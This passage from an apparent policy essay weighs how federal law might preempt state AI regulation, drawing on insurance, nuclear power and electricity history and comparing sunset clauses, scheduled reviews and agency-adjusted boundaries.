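For AI, this view leads Bullock to one-to-one preemption, in which a federal rule displaces only state rules on the same subject. A federal requirement that developers protect whistleblowers, for example, would displace state whistleblower rules for AI but not laws about self-driving cars. He thinks that if Congress wants a subject left unregulated, it should decide that openly and only for a narrow area. He worries that a broad ban on state rules would keep people from learning which ones are useful and give Congress less reason to pass a federal law later.

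Supporters of early preemption reply that state rules may be hard to remove once companies, officials and lawyers have organized their work around them. Bullock accepts this risk and grants that his approach will let some bad state laws take effect. He thinks those laws will strengthen the case for overriding them, as Colorado's first AI law did even before it took effect.

Insurance is a good example for the other side. States began regulating it in the 1850s. In 1944 the Supreme Court ruled that insurance sold across state lines was interstate commerce, which gave Congress a clear opportunity to take over. Instead, Congress passed a law the next year leaving the business mainly to the states, and companies still deal with fifty regulators. Whether that is a failure is debatable, since state supervision has some defenders, but it shows that waiting can decide who regulates.

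Nuclear power doesn't fit Bullock's pattern very well either. Congress put the technology under a federal monopoly in 1946, before a civilian industry existed, and opened it to private companies in 1954. In 1959 it let states take over the regulation of some radioactive materials. The federal government therefore started with nearly all the authority and later gave some to the states. It could do this because it had built the technology and had most of the experts. Neither is true of AI, where private companies employ most of the people who understand the newest models.

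Electricity is also a weaker example than it first appears. The step-by-step process included the eight-year Attleboro gap. A federal line can also become as hard to change as state rules. Congress never moved the wholesale line after drawing it, even when it gave FERC new powers in 2005.

The argument for going step by step is therefore strongest for everyday uses of AI, where states are trying different rules and a mistake in one state does limited harm. It is weaker for dangers that could spread across the country from one model, because waiting to see which state handles those best could be harmful. Bullock himself would prefer that the federal government lead on the most advanced models.

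### Ways to revise the line

A sunset clause makes Congress revisit preemption by ending it unless Congress votes to renew it. Dean Ball, whose earlier proposal with Rozenshtein would have displaced state rules on models, later suggested preempting four kinds of state law for three years. Bullock thought two years might be better, noting that the public had not yet seen ChatGPT three years before he wrote.

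Sunset clauses often fail to produce a real review. After the 2001 terrorist attacks, Congress created a three-year program to share insurers' losses from terrorism and has kept extending it, as it did with the ban on taxing internet access. Once companies rely on a provision, letting it expire looks disruptive, and Congress can just extend the date. But if Congress is deadlocked, a sunset favors the states because they regain their power without a vote. That makes short-term preemption easier for state officials to accept, but less valuable to a company making ten-year plans for a data center or product line.

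The wording also affects whether states face a gap when preemption ends. Because the June draft covered establishing a law as well as enforcing one, a state might have had to wait three years before it could pass a replacement, and its legislature might not have been in session then. Drafters can avoid a gap by letting states pass laws during the final year that take effect when preemption ends.

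A scheduled review requires an agency to study the line at fixed intervals and recommend changes. Companies don't face the threat of a sudden change in the rules, but no one has to act on the recommendations. Congress could have ignored the June draft's yearly recommendations on definitions, for example. Reviews can also run late. Congress requires the FCC to review its limits on owning television and radio stations every four years, but the FCC didn't finish the review due in 2018 until December 2023, after a court set a deadline.

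An expert agency can redraw the line without waiting for Congress. This suits technical boundaries that go out of date quickly, such as the amount of computing power that makes a model "frontier". Letting an agency decide which government regulates a whole subject is riskier, because the agency could reverse its decision under a new administration, as the trucking agency did. Courts would also check every change against the statute, so Congress would have to state what the agency may adjust and within what limits.

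These methods can work together. Suppose a federal rule on reporting AI incidents took effect in January 2028, with a clause displacing state reporting rules for three years. An agency could update the definition of a serious incident as models changed. By January 2030 it would have to publish how many incidents companies had reported, how many the states had discovered on their own, and what the reports had cost. States could then pass new laws to take effect in January 2031 if Congress did not renew the clause. Congress might renew it without reading the report, but the figures would be public when members voted.
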